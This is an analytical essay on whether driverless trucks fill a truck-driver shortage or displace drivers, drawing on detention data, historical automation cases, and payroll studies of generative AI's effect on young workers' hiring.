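The median driver in Viscelli's interviews earned 58.5 cents a mile. At an assumed average speed of 55 miles an hour, that is $32 for each hour of driving. Typical weekly pay was about $1,400, and a driver earning the median rate would have to drive 2,393 miles, or 43.5 hours, to make that much. Drivers also reported roughly 20 hours a week of work other than driving. Only about a third were paid anything for that time, and those who were called the pay infrequent and insignificant.

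| | Hours driving | Hours not driving | Weekly pay | Pay per hour worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting only driving time | 43.5 | – | $1,400 | $32.18 |
| Counting all working time | 43.5 | 20 | $1,400 | $22.05 |
| 3.5 unpaid hours become driving | 47 | 16.5 | $1,513 | $23.82 |
| 6 unpaid hours become driving | 49.5 | 14 | $1,593 | $25.09 |

Unpaid time cuts hourly pay by almost a third. Replacing six hours of it with driving would raise hourly pay by 13.8 percent without any change in the mileage rate. By the earlier rough estimate, a raise of about that size would attract 60,000 more people to long-distance truckload. Drivers might value the extra pay less than a raise, because they would have to drive more to earn it. Still, the comparison suggests that carriers and their customers could fill many of the open driving jobs by wasting less of drivers' time.

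The example combines a median rate with average hours and pay from a small group, and its speed is a guess. Still, the resulting 63.5-hour week is close to the median of 62 hours for long-haul employees that *Truck driver relative pay and motor carrier safety performance* cites from a federal health survey. Weekly pay has not changed much since the interviews. ATRI reports that average weekly pay in federal data on long-distance trucking first passed $1,300 in January and February 2026, then fell in March and April.

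Carriers might make up for long waits by offering a higher mileage rate. *Compensation and crash incidence*, a study based on a national survey of driver wages, suggests that drivers with more unpaid time may get slightly higher rates, but that the higher rates only partly compensate them for that time.

### Waiting at warehouses

Drivers spend much of their unpaid time waiting to load or unload, which the industry calls detention. ATRI's *Costs and Consequences of Truck Driver Detention* (2024) has the most detailed recent figures. It counts only the delay beyond the first two hours at each stop, because most carriers start charging customers at that point. It leaves out less-than-truckload carriers, which generally don't consider detention a problem.

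The table's column for lost pay with detention pay is ATRI's estimate, which assumes drivers receive the usual $20 to $29 per hour of detention. The last column uses ATRI's figures for normal hourly pay to show what drivers lose if they receive no detention pay.

| Type of freight | Detention per driver, 2023 | Lost pay a year, with detention pay | Lost pay a year, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerated | 209 hours | $1,284 | $5,472 |
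| Specialized, such as flatbed and tanker | 118 hours | $640 | $4,048 |
| Ordinary truckload (dry van) | 173 hours | $889 | $4,868 |

Nearly 97 percent of the carriers in ATRI's survey said they offered detention pay. That is hard to reconcile with what Viscelli's drivers said, unless many carriers attach conditions or pay only when the customer pays them. Many drivers probably lose an amount between the figures in the two columns. Neither column includes the first two hours at each stop, which are often unpaid too.

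Customers have little reason to hurry. Truckload carriers collected a fee in only 43.5 percent of cases, and the median fee was $50 an hour, about half the revenue a truck would otherwise have earned.

Detention also leads drivers to quit. In the driver survey, 34.6 percent said they had at some point left a carrier because of it. Among those who hauled refrigerated freight, the share was 45.2 percent. The survey had 587 respondents, according to Transport Topics' *ATRI Finds Truck Drivers Detained on 39% of Deliveries*, and drivers who were angry about waiting may have been more likely to respond. But ATRI also found lower turnover at carriers whose trucks spent less time at each stop.

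The Transportation Department's inspector general estimated in 2018 that an extra 15 minutes at the average stop raises the crash rate by 6.2 percent, or about 6,500 crashes a year, according to the OOIDA Foundation's *2019 Detention Time Survey* (2020). Drivers may speed to make up for lost time. ATRI's *New Research Documents Substantial Financial and Safety Impacts from Truck Driver Detention* (2024) reports that detained trucks drove 14.6 percent faster than others, but they also drove faster on the way to the warehouses that delayed them. ATRI thinks drivers expected the delays, but those warehouses may be near faster roads.

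ATRI estimated that without detention, truckload carriers could move the same freight with 7.4 percent fewer trucks. Its figures for all three types of freight imply that carriers would need about 59,000 fewer trucks, which is close to the low end of the shortage that Aurora attributes to ATA. This is an upper limit, since no warehouse will load every truck within two hours. But the estimate comes from a group associated with ATA, which has no obvious motive to make the shortage look avoidable. FMCSA has commissioned a new study of detention because it needs data from more carriers, and it planned to include about 80 carriers and 2,500 drivers.

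### Correll's 18 minutes

David Correll, a research scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told a House committee in November 2021 that the country was short of working hours rather than drivers. His *Written Testimony of David HC Correll, PhD* (2021) draws on the electronic logs of about 4,000 long-haul drivers at two carriers between 2016 and 2020. He estimated that long-haul truckload drivers drive an average of 6.5 hours per working day, although the law allows 11, leaving about 40 percent of the country's trucking capacity unused.

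Correll then compared the unused time with ATA's estimate of 80,000 missing drivers. That number was about 4.4 percent of the country's 1.8 million heavy-truck drivers, so existing drivers could do the missing work by driving that much longer. On a 6.5-hour day that is 17 minutes, which he rounded up to 18.

The arithmetic is right, but the calculation spreads the work over every heavy-truck driver in the country. ATA says the shortage is in long-distance truckload, and Correll measured the 6.5-hour day only among long-haul truckload drivers. The answer changes a great deal with the number of drivers who share the work:

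| Who does the extra driving | Number | Extra driving a day |
|---|---|---|
| All heavy-truck drivers | 1.8 million | 17 minutes |
| One driver for each for-hire truck in ATRI's study | 873,000 | 36 minutes |
| General long-distance truckload drivers | 313,000 | 100 minutes |

An extra 100 minutes would still fit within the 4.5 unused hours, but it would require a big change in how warehouses and carriers work. Drivers also need some of those hours to load, refuel and inspect their trucks. Federal rules stop them from driving once they have worked 60 hours in seven days or 70 in eight, so nobody can drive 11 hours every day of the week.

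Detention, as ATRI defines it, accounts for only a small part of the unused time, although MIT News' *Are supply chains stuck in detention?* attributes much of that time to it. An ordinary truckload driver's 173 hours of detention a year come to about 42 minutes on each of 250 working days, or 15 percent of the gap. Eliminating detention would free up more than the 17 or 36 minutes in the table, but less than half of the 100 minutes. The rest would have to come from the first two hours at each stop, when some drivers are waiting and others are loading, or from better scheduling between loads.

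Some of this time seems recoverable. In Correll's logs, warehouses handled trucks much faster when they arrived during the first shift, from about 5 or 6 a.m. to 2 or 3 p.m., so warehouses can evidently work faster than they usually do. When market pay for drivers was higher, they drove more from Friday to Sunday but no more from Tuesday to Thursday. Correll inferred that warehouses, not drivers' willingness, limited midweek driving. If he is right, some newly hired drivers would wait in the same lines. His evidence comes from two carriers, though, and waits may differ at the thousands of small ones.

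A year and a half later, in the FreightWaves interview *Is Washington stepping up for truck drivers?*, he proposed that the government grade warehouses from A to D, as cities grade restaurants. Carriers could then charge more to serve the slow ones.

### Whether machines should take the bad jobs

Supporters of driverless trucks can accept all this and still argue that some of the work is too bad for anyone to do. A parent who spends three weeks away from home doesn't get that time back by being paid more. Customers might not pay enough to cover a wage that makes up for the lost time, and drivers who accept less may do so only because they have few choices. A machine doesn't need sleep or time with a family. If it can do the job safely, keeping people in the cab to protect their employment would also keep exposing them to the harm.

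This argument is better than the one about a shortage, and it doesn't depend on ATA's numbers. But people who use it can no longer promise that automation replaces no one. They are claiming that replacing drivers is good for the drivers, which is true only if the machines take over the bad jobs and the drivers find better ones.

Carriers could fix much of what makes truckload work bad without automation. Less-than-truckload carriers, for example, already give drivers regular schedules. Nights away are harder to avoid on very long or irregular trips, although carriers can shorten some absences by having drivers hand off trailers partway. The case for automation is therefore strongest for long, irregular trips that keep drivers away for weeks.

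Carriers have reasons to begin with the routes on which human drivers tend to have better jobs. The expense of preparing driverless trucks for a road is easier to recover on a route with freight every day. Lockridge's magazine reported in October that Kodiak, another developer, had lined up a new freight lane in Texas as it prepared for a driverless highway launch. A truck that can run day and night also loses money whenever it waits, so it suits trips between terminals where loaded trailers are ready.

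The routes that carriers automate first will probably be long, which makes them worse for drivers, but also regular, which makes them better. Carriers could show which matters more by publishing data from before driverless trucks took over each route, covering pay, driver turnover and nights away from home. Until they do, the claim that these are "less desirable routes" rests on a customer's description.

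It is also too early to know what happens to former drivers, because few driverless trucks are in service. Some may face the same choice as the driver who considered the waste-management job. Forty hours at $24.50 would pay $980 a week, 30 percent less than the typical $1,400 in the interviews. But he would work about 23 fewer hours, earn more per hour and sleep at home. Many people would call that a better job, though perhaps not someone who needs the larger paycheck to cover a mortgage. He could also take the job without automation, which would only increase the number of people competing for it.

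The new local jobs that developers promise would consist largely of moving trailers between warehouses and highway terminals. If driverless trucks take over the highway driving, human drivers will still do most of the waiting at warehouses. Suppose a local driver spends 25 hours a week driving at 30 miles an hour and another 25 hours at warehouses. At 58.5 cents a mile, the driver would earn $439 a week, or less than $9 an hour. At $24.50 for every hour worked, the driver would earn $1,225. Carriers would have to pay by the hour, or pay much more per mile, for these jobs to be better than the ones they replaced.

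## Filling an empty post and replacing a worker

If long-distance drivers end up in local jobs that pay less, driverless trucks will have left them worse off even if no carrier dismisses anyone. Premise 3 of the industry's argument is that the machines will do no more work than the driver shortage leaves undone. Premise 4 is that current drivers will keep their work, hours and bargaining power. Testing these premises requires a definition of "replace" that does not depend on whether anyone was fired.

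### What would have happened without the machine

A machine fills a post if nobody would have done the work without it. It replaces a worker if somebody would have. In amounts of work:

work replaced = human work without the machines − human work with them

work filled = machine work − work replaced

The hypothetical carrier from the start of this discussion had work for 100 drivers but employed only 90. It would have kept all 90 without the machines, but they did the work of 40 drivers, so it needed only 60. The machines therefore filled ten empty posts and replaced 30 drivers.

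Nobody can observe what the carrier would have done without the machines, and comparing its workforce before and after can be misleading. Suppose its freight grows by 30 percent, so that it has work for 130 drivers and can keep all 90 it employs while machines do the rest. The workforce has not changed, so the machines seem to have replaced nobody. But if the carrier would otherwise have raised pay and hired another 25 drivers, the machines replaced those 25 and filled the 15 posts that would have stayed empty.

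Whether a driverless truck fills a gap or replaces a worker also depends on how long the post would have stayed empty. If a carrier usually refills a seat in four weeks, a driverless truck that takes over an empty seat spends four weeks doing work that nobody would have done and the rest of the year doing work that a new driver would have done, so only about 8 percent of its first year's work fills a gap. The share would be much higher for a seat that had stayed empty for a year despite a competitive offer. The number of vacancies on a given day is therefore a poor guide to how much work machines can do without replacing anyone.

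Machines can also increase the amount of human work, by making a service cheap enough to attract more customers or by making a job easier so that more people stay in it. In either case the "work replaced" is negative, and the case for the industry's claim is stronger than the industry usually makes it.

### Five kinds of loss

Workers can lose from automation in at least five ways, and most of them do not involve a dismissal.

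| What is lost | Who loses it | Where to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| A current job, through a layoff | Current workers | Layoff notices and unemployment claims |
| A post the employer does not refill when someone leaves | Whoever would have taken it next | Shrinking workforces with few layoffs |
| Hours, or miles for drivers paid by the mile | Current workers | Weekly hours and earnings |
| A raise | Current workers and new recruits | Pay at similar employers without the machines |
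| A first job in the occupation | Beginners | Age and experience of new recruits |

Leaving posts empty can hurt drivers in long-distance truckload, because most who leave a carrier expect to drive for someone else rather than retire. A carrier with 1,000 drivers and 90 percent turnover could stop hiring for 12 weeks and shrink by about 190 drivers without laying anyone off. If every carrier did this at once, drivers who had quit one company would find no job at another. They would be out of work but counted as having left voluntarily, and workers who quit generally cannot claim unemployment benefits.

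Lost miles are just as easy to overlook, because the driver's mileage rate and the number of people the carrier employs stay the same. A driver who is paid by the mile and earns $1,400 a week loses $140 of it if a driverless truck takes over a tenth of the miles.

Aurora's president has given an assurance that drivers will be in demand until they choose to retire. That could come true even if their pay stagnated and carriers stopped hiring beginners.

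### A raise that never comes

The hardest case for these definitions is a carrier that automates only a route it cannot staff. The carrier in the earlier example had 90 drivers at $30 an hour and ten empty seats. An hour of a driver's work brought in $39 after fuel and other costs, and the carrier preferred to leave the seats empty. Suppose the empty seats are all on one route and freight rates have risen, so that an hour now brings in $42. The carrier could attract ten more drivers by paying everyone $31 an hour, or run the route with driverless trucks that cost $35 for each hour of a driver's work they do.

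| Carrier's choice | Drivers | Hourly pay | Carrier's profit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the route empty | 90 | $30 | $1,080 |
| Raise pay and hire ten drivers | 100 | $31 | $1,100 |
| Automate the route | 90 | $30 | $1,150 |

If the carrier had no driverless trucks, it would raise pay to $31 an hour and attract ten recruits. By automating the route instead, it replaces those recruits and denies each of the other 90 drivers a raise of a dollar an hour, or $3,000 over a year of 3,000 hours. It can still truthfully announce that no driver lost a job and that the route had been vacant.

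The trucks also cost more than drivers. A truck costs $35 an hour and a new driver would cost $31, but hiring ten drivers means giving 90 others a raise. The ten would add $400 an hour to the carrier's wage bill, or $40 for each new driver, so the carrier prefers the trucks. A carrier with some power over wages may therefore automate a route that people could run more cheaply. Where no single carrier can influence pay, drivers can still miss out on a raise, because each carrier that automates slightly reduces the demand for drivers across the market.

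At $39 an hour, however, the carrier would have left the seats empty, so automating the route costs its 90 drivers nothing for now. Two carriers with the same vacancies could buy the same trucks, but only the one that was about to raise pay would be holding down its drivers' pay. Pay was rising in 2026, which makes it more likely that automation would hold pay down, although the roughly 200 driverless trucks that Aurora planned to have by the end of the year are far too few to affect the pay of two million drivers.

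A defender of the carrier could reply that nobody is entitled to a raise they have not received. A new highway that lets each driver haul more freight might also hold down pay, but few people would say it had replaced anyone. Part of the current scarcity exists only because the government has taken licenses away from other drivers. Cheaper freight also benefits customers, including truck drivers. These are good reasons not to treat every lost raise as a wrong. But the industry argues that drivers lose nothing, not that their losses are acceptable, so premise 4 fails if scarcity would have raised pay and machines prevented it.

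### Two sudden losses of farm workers

In American agriculture, for example, pay did not rise as expected when farms lost foreign workers. From 1942 to 1964, the bracero program brought Mexican men to the United States for seasonal farm work. The government ended the program largely because it expected growers to hire more Americans and pay them better. *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (Clemens, Lewis and Postel, 2018) examines what happened after this decision shut out almost half a million braceros.

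The economists measured how heavily each state's farms had relied on braceros. If scarcity raised pay, farm wages should have grown faster after 1964 in the states that lost the most workers. They also calculated how large the effect should have been if growers had kept the same crops and methods. They found no measurable effect on the farm labor market, and their results were inconsistent with an effect of the size they had calculated.

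Growers had changed their methods instead. A tomato-harvesting machine was already on sale, but few growers used it while braceros were available. By the end of the 1960s, machines picked nearly all of California's canning tomatoes. For some crops that no machine could harvest, growers planted less.

This supports premise 3 fairly well. The machines took over work that braceros had done, and American farm workers do not appear to have lost jobs as a result. The braceros lost their jobs because the law changed. The case supports premise 4 much less, because American workers did not get the raise that the loss of so many competitors should have brought them. A study that finds no effect cannot prove that there was none, and if workers moved between states, pay may have risen everywhere, which would hide part of the effect. Still, the case resembles trucking in an important way, since the government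 removed part of the workforce when a machine was ready to do the work.

Landowners adopted machines more slowly after the Mississippi River flooded in 1927. *When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu, 2013) compares flooded counties with similar nearby counties that stayed dry. Many Black farm workers left the flooded counties immediately, and the Black population stayed lower for decades. Over time, landowners there modernized their farms and used more machinery and other capital than landowners in the dry counties.

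The workers had left before the machines arrived, so the flood also fits premise 3. It suggests that cheap labor had been delaying mechanization, as it had on farms that used braceros. But Hornbeck and Naidu found that landowners had tried to stop Black workers from leaving, because they profited from the old system of low-wage labor. Landowners would have had little reason to do this if machines had been an equally good substitute. The study is mainly about population and farming methods, so it is weak evidence on premise 4. Many of those who left may have found better pay elsewhere, but that gain would have come from leaving rather than from the machines.

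The two cases suggest that a labor shortage gives workers less bargaining power when a machine is ready to do their work. In 1990, the only ways to meet a driver shortage were to hire more drivers, ship less freight or move more of it by rail. In 2026, a carrier in Texas can also use driverless trucks, and this option will matter more as developers build more of them.

### Aging countries and robots

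An aging population reduces the supply of workers more gradually. In *Demographics and Automation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021) argued that aging makes middle-aged workers scarce in manual production jobs, and that manufacturers respond by automating. They found more robots and other automation technology in countries that were aging faster, and more robot-related activity in the parts of the United States that were aging faster. Aging alone accounted for about 35 percent of the variation in robot adoption among countries.

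This may help explain why factories in the United States, which has a comparatively young population, had only 9.1 industrial robots per thousand workers in 2014. NBER's *Automation Can Be a Response to an Aging Workforce* notes that Japan had significantly more.

The study is good evidence that employers automate because workers are scarce, as developers of driverless trucks also say. It does not establish premise 3, because a country can respond to a shortage of 100,000 workers by installing machines that do the work of 150,000. Acemoglu and Restrepo measured how many robots employers installed but did not compare that number with the size of the shortage.

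Their evidence counts against premise 4. In aging countries, productivity in the industries best suited to automation rose relative to other industries, but workers' share of income fell. Workers did not necessarily become poorer, since a smaller share of a larger total can still mean higher pay, but they did not capture the full benefit of being scarce.

### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

The best evidence for the industry's claim comes from nursing homes in Japan, where care workers are hard to find and keep. *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, by Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, tracks individual homes over time and records which robots they used and for which tasks. Some robots helped staff lift residents or helped residents move about, and others monitored residents, for example while they slept.

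Homes that adopted robots also employed more people and kept them longer. The link was strongest for monitoring robots and for care workers without regular permanent jobs. As robots took over some tasks, staff spent more of their time on what the researchers call "human touch" care. The homes used physical restraints less, and fewer residents had pressure ulcers. But in a research brief for the Cato Institute, the same researchers reported more falls in homes with robots that helped residents move.

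A nursing home that is expanding may buy robots and hire staff at the same time, so these results do not prove that the robots caused the hiring. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by comparing places with more and less generous government subsidies for robots. If the subsidies affected staffing only by making robots cheaper, differences in staffing between those places show the effect of the robots. The paper finds that robots made it easier to keep staff and increased the number of care workers and nurses on flexible contracts. The method would overstate the benefit if places with generous robot subsidies also helped nursing homes recruit in other ways.

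This evidence supports Premise 3. The homes employed more people than they would have without robots, so by the definition above the robots replaced nobody overall. Stanford's Asia-Pacific Research Center could reasonably title its announcement of the findings *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*.

Premise 4 has less support here, though more than it had on American farms. Staff kept their jobs and became less likely to leave. But the growth was in flexible jobs, which may be less secure, and an earlier version of the subsidy study found that regular nurses' monthly pay fell. The researchers thought this reflected a lighter workload. If that meant fewer night shifts or less overtime, nurses may have welcomed it, but any who needed the money would have been worse off.

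The comparison with trucking is also limited. A robot that watches a sleeping resident does one part of a care worker's job, while a driverless truck does nearly all of a highway driver's. Japan also generally requires care homes to have at least one nurse or care worker for every three residents, so a home could not have dismissed many workers even if robots had made them unnecessary. American carriers face no such rule, although the Teamsters' proposal to require a human operator in every cab would create one.

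The Japanese nursing-home studies make a better case for driver aids, such as automatic braking and steering assistance, than for driverless trucks. In the cost model discussed earlier, turnover falls if such aids make each load less tiring, and easier work seems to have reduced turnover among care workers.

### Why layoff counts miss beginners

In all these studies, the workers who might lose out were already in the occupation or had recently left it. But people who would otherwise have been hired can lose out too. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 workers, and 100 leave every year. If employers hire 50 people a year instead of 100, the occupation shrinks to 900 workers after two years without any layoffs.

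Layoff notices and unemployment claims cover people who had a job and lost it. They miss people whom an employer would otherwise have hired, who may be working in a shop or still be in school. Nobody can identify the 100 people who would have joined the occupation, and those people probably don't know they would have. The loss is visible only in hiring, and most clearly among the young. People are between 22 and 25 for only four years, so the number of workers that age in an occupation depends almost entirely on recent hiring.

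The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from office work and generative AI, which produces text and computer code. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, first released in August 2025. Their main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at firms that used ADP continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of each occupation's tasks a language model could help automate. The most exposed group includes software development and customer service.

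Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. At those rates, an exposed occupation with 100 young workers in 2022 would have 89 in June 2026, which is 19 percent fewer than the 110 it would have had if it had grown as fast as the less exposed groups. In July 2025 the shortfall was 15 percent. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent.

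The gap came from hiring, not layoffs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that fewer young people were leaving their employers than in 2022, and that departures had fallen at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. Base pay followed similar trends in exposed and other occupations, so employers seem to have adjusted by hiring fewer beginners instead of paying them less.

How people use AI also matters. The economists used data from the AI company Anthropic on whether people delegate tasks to its Claude model or work on them with it. Employment of young workers fell most in occupations where people mainly delegate tasks to AI, and did not fall in the same way where people mainly work with it. This difference resembles the one between a driverless truck and a nursing-home robot.

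### Critics of the payroll evidence

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have proved that AI caused the decline, and critics have suggested several other causes. Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet have argued that the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, may explain much of the timing. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, the gap between the most and least AI-exposed groups stayed at about 18 percent. It also kept growing long after rates had peaked.

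Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler blame remote work, which may make beginners harder to train. In their data from online professional profiles and job postings, accounting for remote work greatly weakens the link between AI and employment, but in the payroll data the same adjustment reduces the gap only from 18 to 15 percent. The two teams used different sources and measured seniority differently, so the disagreement is unresolved.

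Education is a more serious problem for the AI explanation. Exposed jobs are mostly graduate jobs, and in the least exposed group no occupation has more than 35 percent college graduates. When the economists compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap fell by half, to 9 percent, and was only marginally significant. In a larger sample of firms it fell to 6 percent, too small to distinguish from zero. Something other than AI may be hurting young graduates, such as lost schooling during the pandemic. But AI may also be best at the kind of knowledge colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education hides part of AI's effect.

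Some of the decline began too early for AI to be the cause. Morgan Frank and colleagues found that AI-exposed jobs were deteriorating before ChatGPT. In the payroll data, exposed jobs for young people boomed relative to other jobs in 2020, then lost ground. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that their relative position has fallen by about 30 percentage points since that peak. About 13 of those points reversed the pandemic boom, and the other 17 took exposed jobs below their 2018 and 2019 level. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's monthly *Canaries dashboard* attributes the earliest declines mostly to causes other than AI. In a February 2026 version of the study, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024 when the fullest set of adjustments was applied.

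ADP's customers are not typical of American employers. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the young workers most and least exposed to AI grew by 13 percentage points in ADP's payroll data but only 2 points in the Census Bureau's large annual survey. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where each has a gap of more than 20 points. The national effect is therefore probably smaller than 19 percent, but the decline in these white-collar industries is unlikely to be specific to ADP's customers.

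### The newest evidence on hiring

The decline continued through the summer of 2026, though at an uneven pace. In June, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed jobs was 4.3 percent lower than a year before, according to ADP Research. Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard* reported that in July it was still 3 percent lower, the 34th month of decline in a row.

The October update of the dashboard includes separate figures for men and women. Over the past year, employment of young women fell by 5.4 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 3.6 percent in the least exposed. For young men, it fell by 3.1 percent in the most exposed and rose by 1.1 percent in the least exposed. Much of young women's recent job losses therefore has little to do with how exposed their occupations are.

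*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) gets closer to the cause by comparing Danish firms that first used AI in 2023 with firms that did not use it. By late 2025, employment at the adopters had fallen 11 percent further below its earlier trend than employment at the other firms. The whole effect came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time workers, and it came from less hiring, not layoffs. Adopters' employment was 25 percent below trend in AI-exposed occupations and 7 percent below in other occupations. Wages did not change in response. The study is not conclusive, because firms that expected to need fewer people may have been more likely to try AI. Still, it found the same pattern of reduced hiring with little change in pay, in a different country and with a different method.

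If employers are hiring fewer beginners, we might expect unemployment among recent graduates to rise. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used government survey data for June, July and August 2026 and found no significant rise relative to earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate had not risen significantly either.

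Both findings can be correct. Young people who cannot get an office job may take another job, and employment of young workers did grow in less exposed occupations. Losing a particular start to a career is a smaller harm than unemployment, though it could still be serious if the other job pays less or teaches them less. Fairlie and Wu's results make it unlikely that AI has yet shut large numbers of graduates out of work.

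Estimates of the total loss of white-collar jobs need the same caution as estimates of missing truck drivers. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. The report's researchers extended the growth of white-collar employment between 2005 and 2019 in a straight line, which gave 33.4 million jobs for 2026. The actual number is 31.9 million, so they concluded that 1.5 million jobs were missing, mainly because employers had not hired people. The American Trucking Associations' consultants also extended past trends in a straight line, and this method doesn't show what causes a gap between the trend and the actual number. The researchers acknowledge that higher interest rates and the end of pandemic overhiring may explain part of the white-collar gap. The fall in white-collar employment since April 2023, about 700,000 jobs,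 is a firmer figure. The rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs over the same period.

### Beginners in trucking

These studies measure exposure to language models, so they do not predict what will happen to truck drivers. But trucking could lose beginners' jobs in the same way. Many drivers start at large truckload carriers, which constantly need beginners because their turnover is high. Private fleets and less-than-truckload carriers have less need to hire people without experience.

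If driverless trucks took over the long truckload routes, every current driver might work until retirement while new drivers lost the usual way into the occupation. Private fleets would eventually have fewer experienced drivers to recruit, and unless they trained their own, they might report a driver shortage that automation had helped to cause. Carriers that run driverless trucks could show whether new drivers are losing this way in by publishing how many first-year drivers they hire.

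## Forecasting how many drivers will lose work

There are still too few driverless trucks to affect hiring nationally, so any estimate of how many drivers will lose work is a forecast. The biggest unknowns are how fast carriers will add the trucks and how many drivers will leave the occupation in the meantime.

### Driverless trucks in late 2026

When Aurora (2025) announced regular driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in May 2025, its trucks had covered 1,200 miles without a driver. By July, Aurora (2025) had three driverless trucks and had begun running them at night, which it said doubled their potential use. It had ten by December, then cut the fleet while it tested new routes and prepared its next model, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Expands Driverless Network for Runs to Phoenix* (2026). An observer sometimes rode in the driverless trucks because one of Aurora's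 partners had asked for one, but the next model would not need one, according to FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso*.

Aurora launched that model in July 2026, when it had ten driverless routes across the southern states. Aurora (2026) expected to finish the year with 200 driverless trucks and said it already had customers for all of them. It also expected Roush, which fits its equipment to the trucks, to reach a rate of 1,000 trucks a year in October.

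The 200 trucks are a target, but Aurora has kept fairly close to its recent targets. In May 2025 it planned to reach El Paso and Phoenix by the end of the year. It opened the El Paso route that fall and was running to Phoenix early in 2026.

Kodiak, its closest rival, already runs trucks with empty cabs, though not yet on long highway trips. At the end of June it had 35 of them in the Permian Basin, an oil-producing region of Texas and New Mexico (Kodiak AI, 2026). Atlas Energy Solutions, which supplies sand to oil wells, had ten in late 2025 (Heavy Duty Trucking). In September, Kodiak's trucks were completing the highway trip between Dallas and Houston without the safety observer taking control, but the observer was still on board (Heavy Duty Trucking, *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks*, 2026). Kodiak planned to remove the observer by the end of the year. On December 1,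 Fisher still described its driverless highway debut as approaching (*Inside Kodiak AI’s push toward driverless long-haul freight*, 2026). DTL Transport has agreed to deploy 75 Kodiak trucks (Guthrie, *Kodiak announces historic order for driverless trucks*, 2026).

Volvo has started hauling freight in Texas with Aurora's software but does not plan to run without drivers until the first quarter of 2027. Waabi, another developer, is confident that its trucks are ready for commercial use, according to Fong, but that does not mean they already run with nobody aboard.

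### Which routes suit the machines

The table sorts companies that work with Aurora or Kodiak by their main kind of freight. Some handle several kinds, and some may not yet have driverless trucks on their own routes.

| Kind of freight | Companies |
|---|---|
| Truckload | Hirschbach, Schneider, Werner, Value Truck, Charger Logistics, Russell Transport |
| Own goods | McLane, a grocery distributor |
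| Parcels and less-than-truckload | FedEx |
| Freight arranged for other companies | Uber Freight, DSV |
| Oilfield supplies | Atlas Energy Solutions |

Most of the carriers are in truckload, where turnover is high and complaints of a shortage are loudest. We would expect this if driverless trucks were going where drivers are hardest to keep, but the routes fit that explanation less well.

Dallas is about 240 miles from Houston, according to *The Most Polite Trucker in America Is a Driverless 18-Wheeler* (Fung, 2026). At 55 miles an hour, a driver can go there and back in less than nine hours and sleep at home. Yet Aurora and Kodiak chose this as their first highway route. Charger Logistics is starting between Dallas and Laredo, which Aurora described as one of Charger's busiest routes in the region. Charger wants to add capacity and use its equipment for more hours a day. These choices suggest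 that developers look for steady freight and easy roads, whether or not drivers dislike the trip.

Fort Worth to El Paso is a better example of a route that drivers avoid. It is 600 miles long, and Aurora told shareholders it is hard to staff and hard for a driver to finish in one day, Trucking Dive reported. At 55 miles an hour, the trip takes just under the 11-hour legal limit, so any delay means a night in the cab.

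Less-than-truckload carriers' regular routes between terminals would suit driverless trucks even better, because the trailers are ready when the tractor arrives and staff at both ends can inspect and refuel it. Turnover on these routes is low, so the carriers have no large shortage of drivers. Nearly every driverless truck would do work that a driver was already doing or would gladly have taken.

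Less-than-truckload routes are harder to automate because the tractors often pull two short trailers, which are harder to control than one long one, and someone has to couple them. Teamsters contracts at some of the largest carriers are another obstacle. But these obstacles would only slow automation, and the higher pay on these routes gives carriers more reason to overcome them. Premise 3 of the industry's argument, that machines will do no more work than the driver shortage leaves undone, could therefore hold for the first few hundred truckload routes and fail as the technology spreads.

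### Forecasts from before the first driverless service

Viscelli's *Driverless?* was the first of four well-known forecasts published between 2018 and 2022. In *Truck-Driving Jobs* (2020), Maury Gittleman and Kristen Monaco set out to correct press reports that automation would soon eliminate two or three million jobs. They pointed out that such figures included delivery drivers and that truck drivers do much besides driving, such as inspecting the truck and securing its load.

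In *Impact of automation on long haul trucking operator-hours in the United States*, Aniruddh Mohan and Parth Vaishnav (2022) measured work in hours instead of jobs. They used a federal survey of shipments to estimate how many hours drivers spend on long trips and how many of those are on highways. In their main scenario, a driver takes the trailer to a terminal near the highway, a self-driving truck hauls it to another terminal, and a second driver delivers it.

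The US Department of Transportation's *Macroeconomic Impacts of Automated Driving Systems in Long-Haul Trucking* (2021) simulated the whole economy under slow, medium and fast adoption. It accounted for the drivers who would leave the occupation each year anyway.

| Forecast | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Viscelli | Machines drive between highway exits | 294,000 jobs at risk |
| Gittleman and Monaco | Machines take over long-haul driving first | Roughly 300,000 to 400,000 jobs at risk |
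| Mohan and Vaishnav | Machines drive between highway terminals | 10% of long-haul hours if limited to southern states, up to 94% in all weather |
| Department of Transportation | Carriers adopt gradually and do not replace everyone who leaves | Layoffs only if adoption is fast, and then of a small share of drivers |

The first three forecasts estimate how much work machines could take over, not how many people will lose a job or when. Only the department tried to forecast layoffs over time. Its reassuring result is compatible with the other three, because jobs can disappear without layoffs if they are cut after workers leave.

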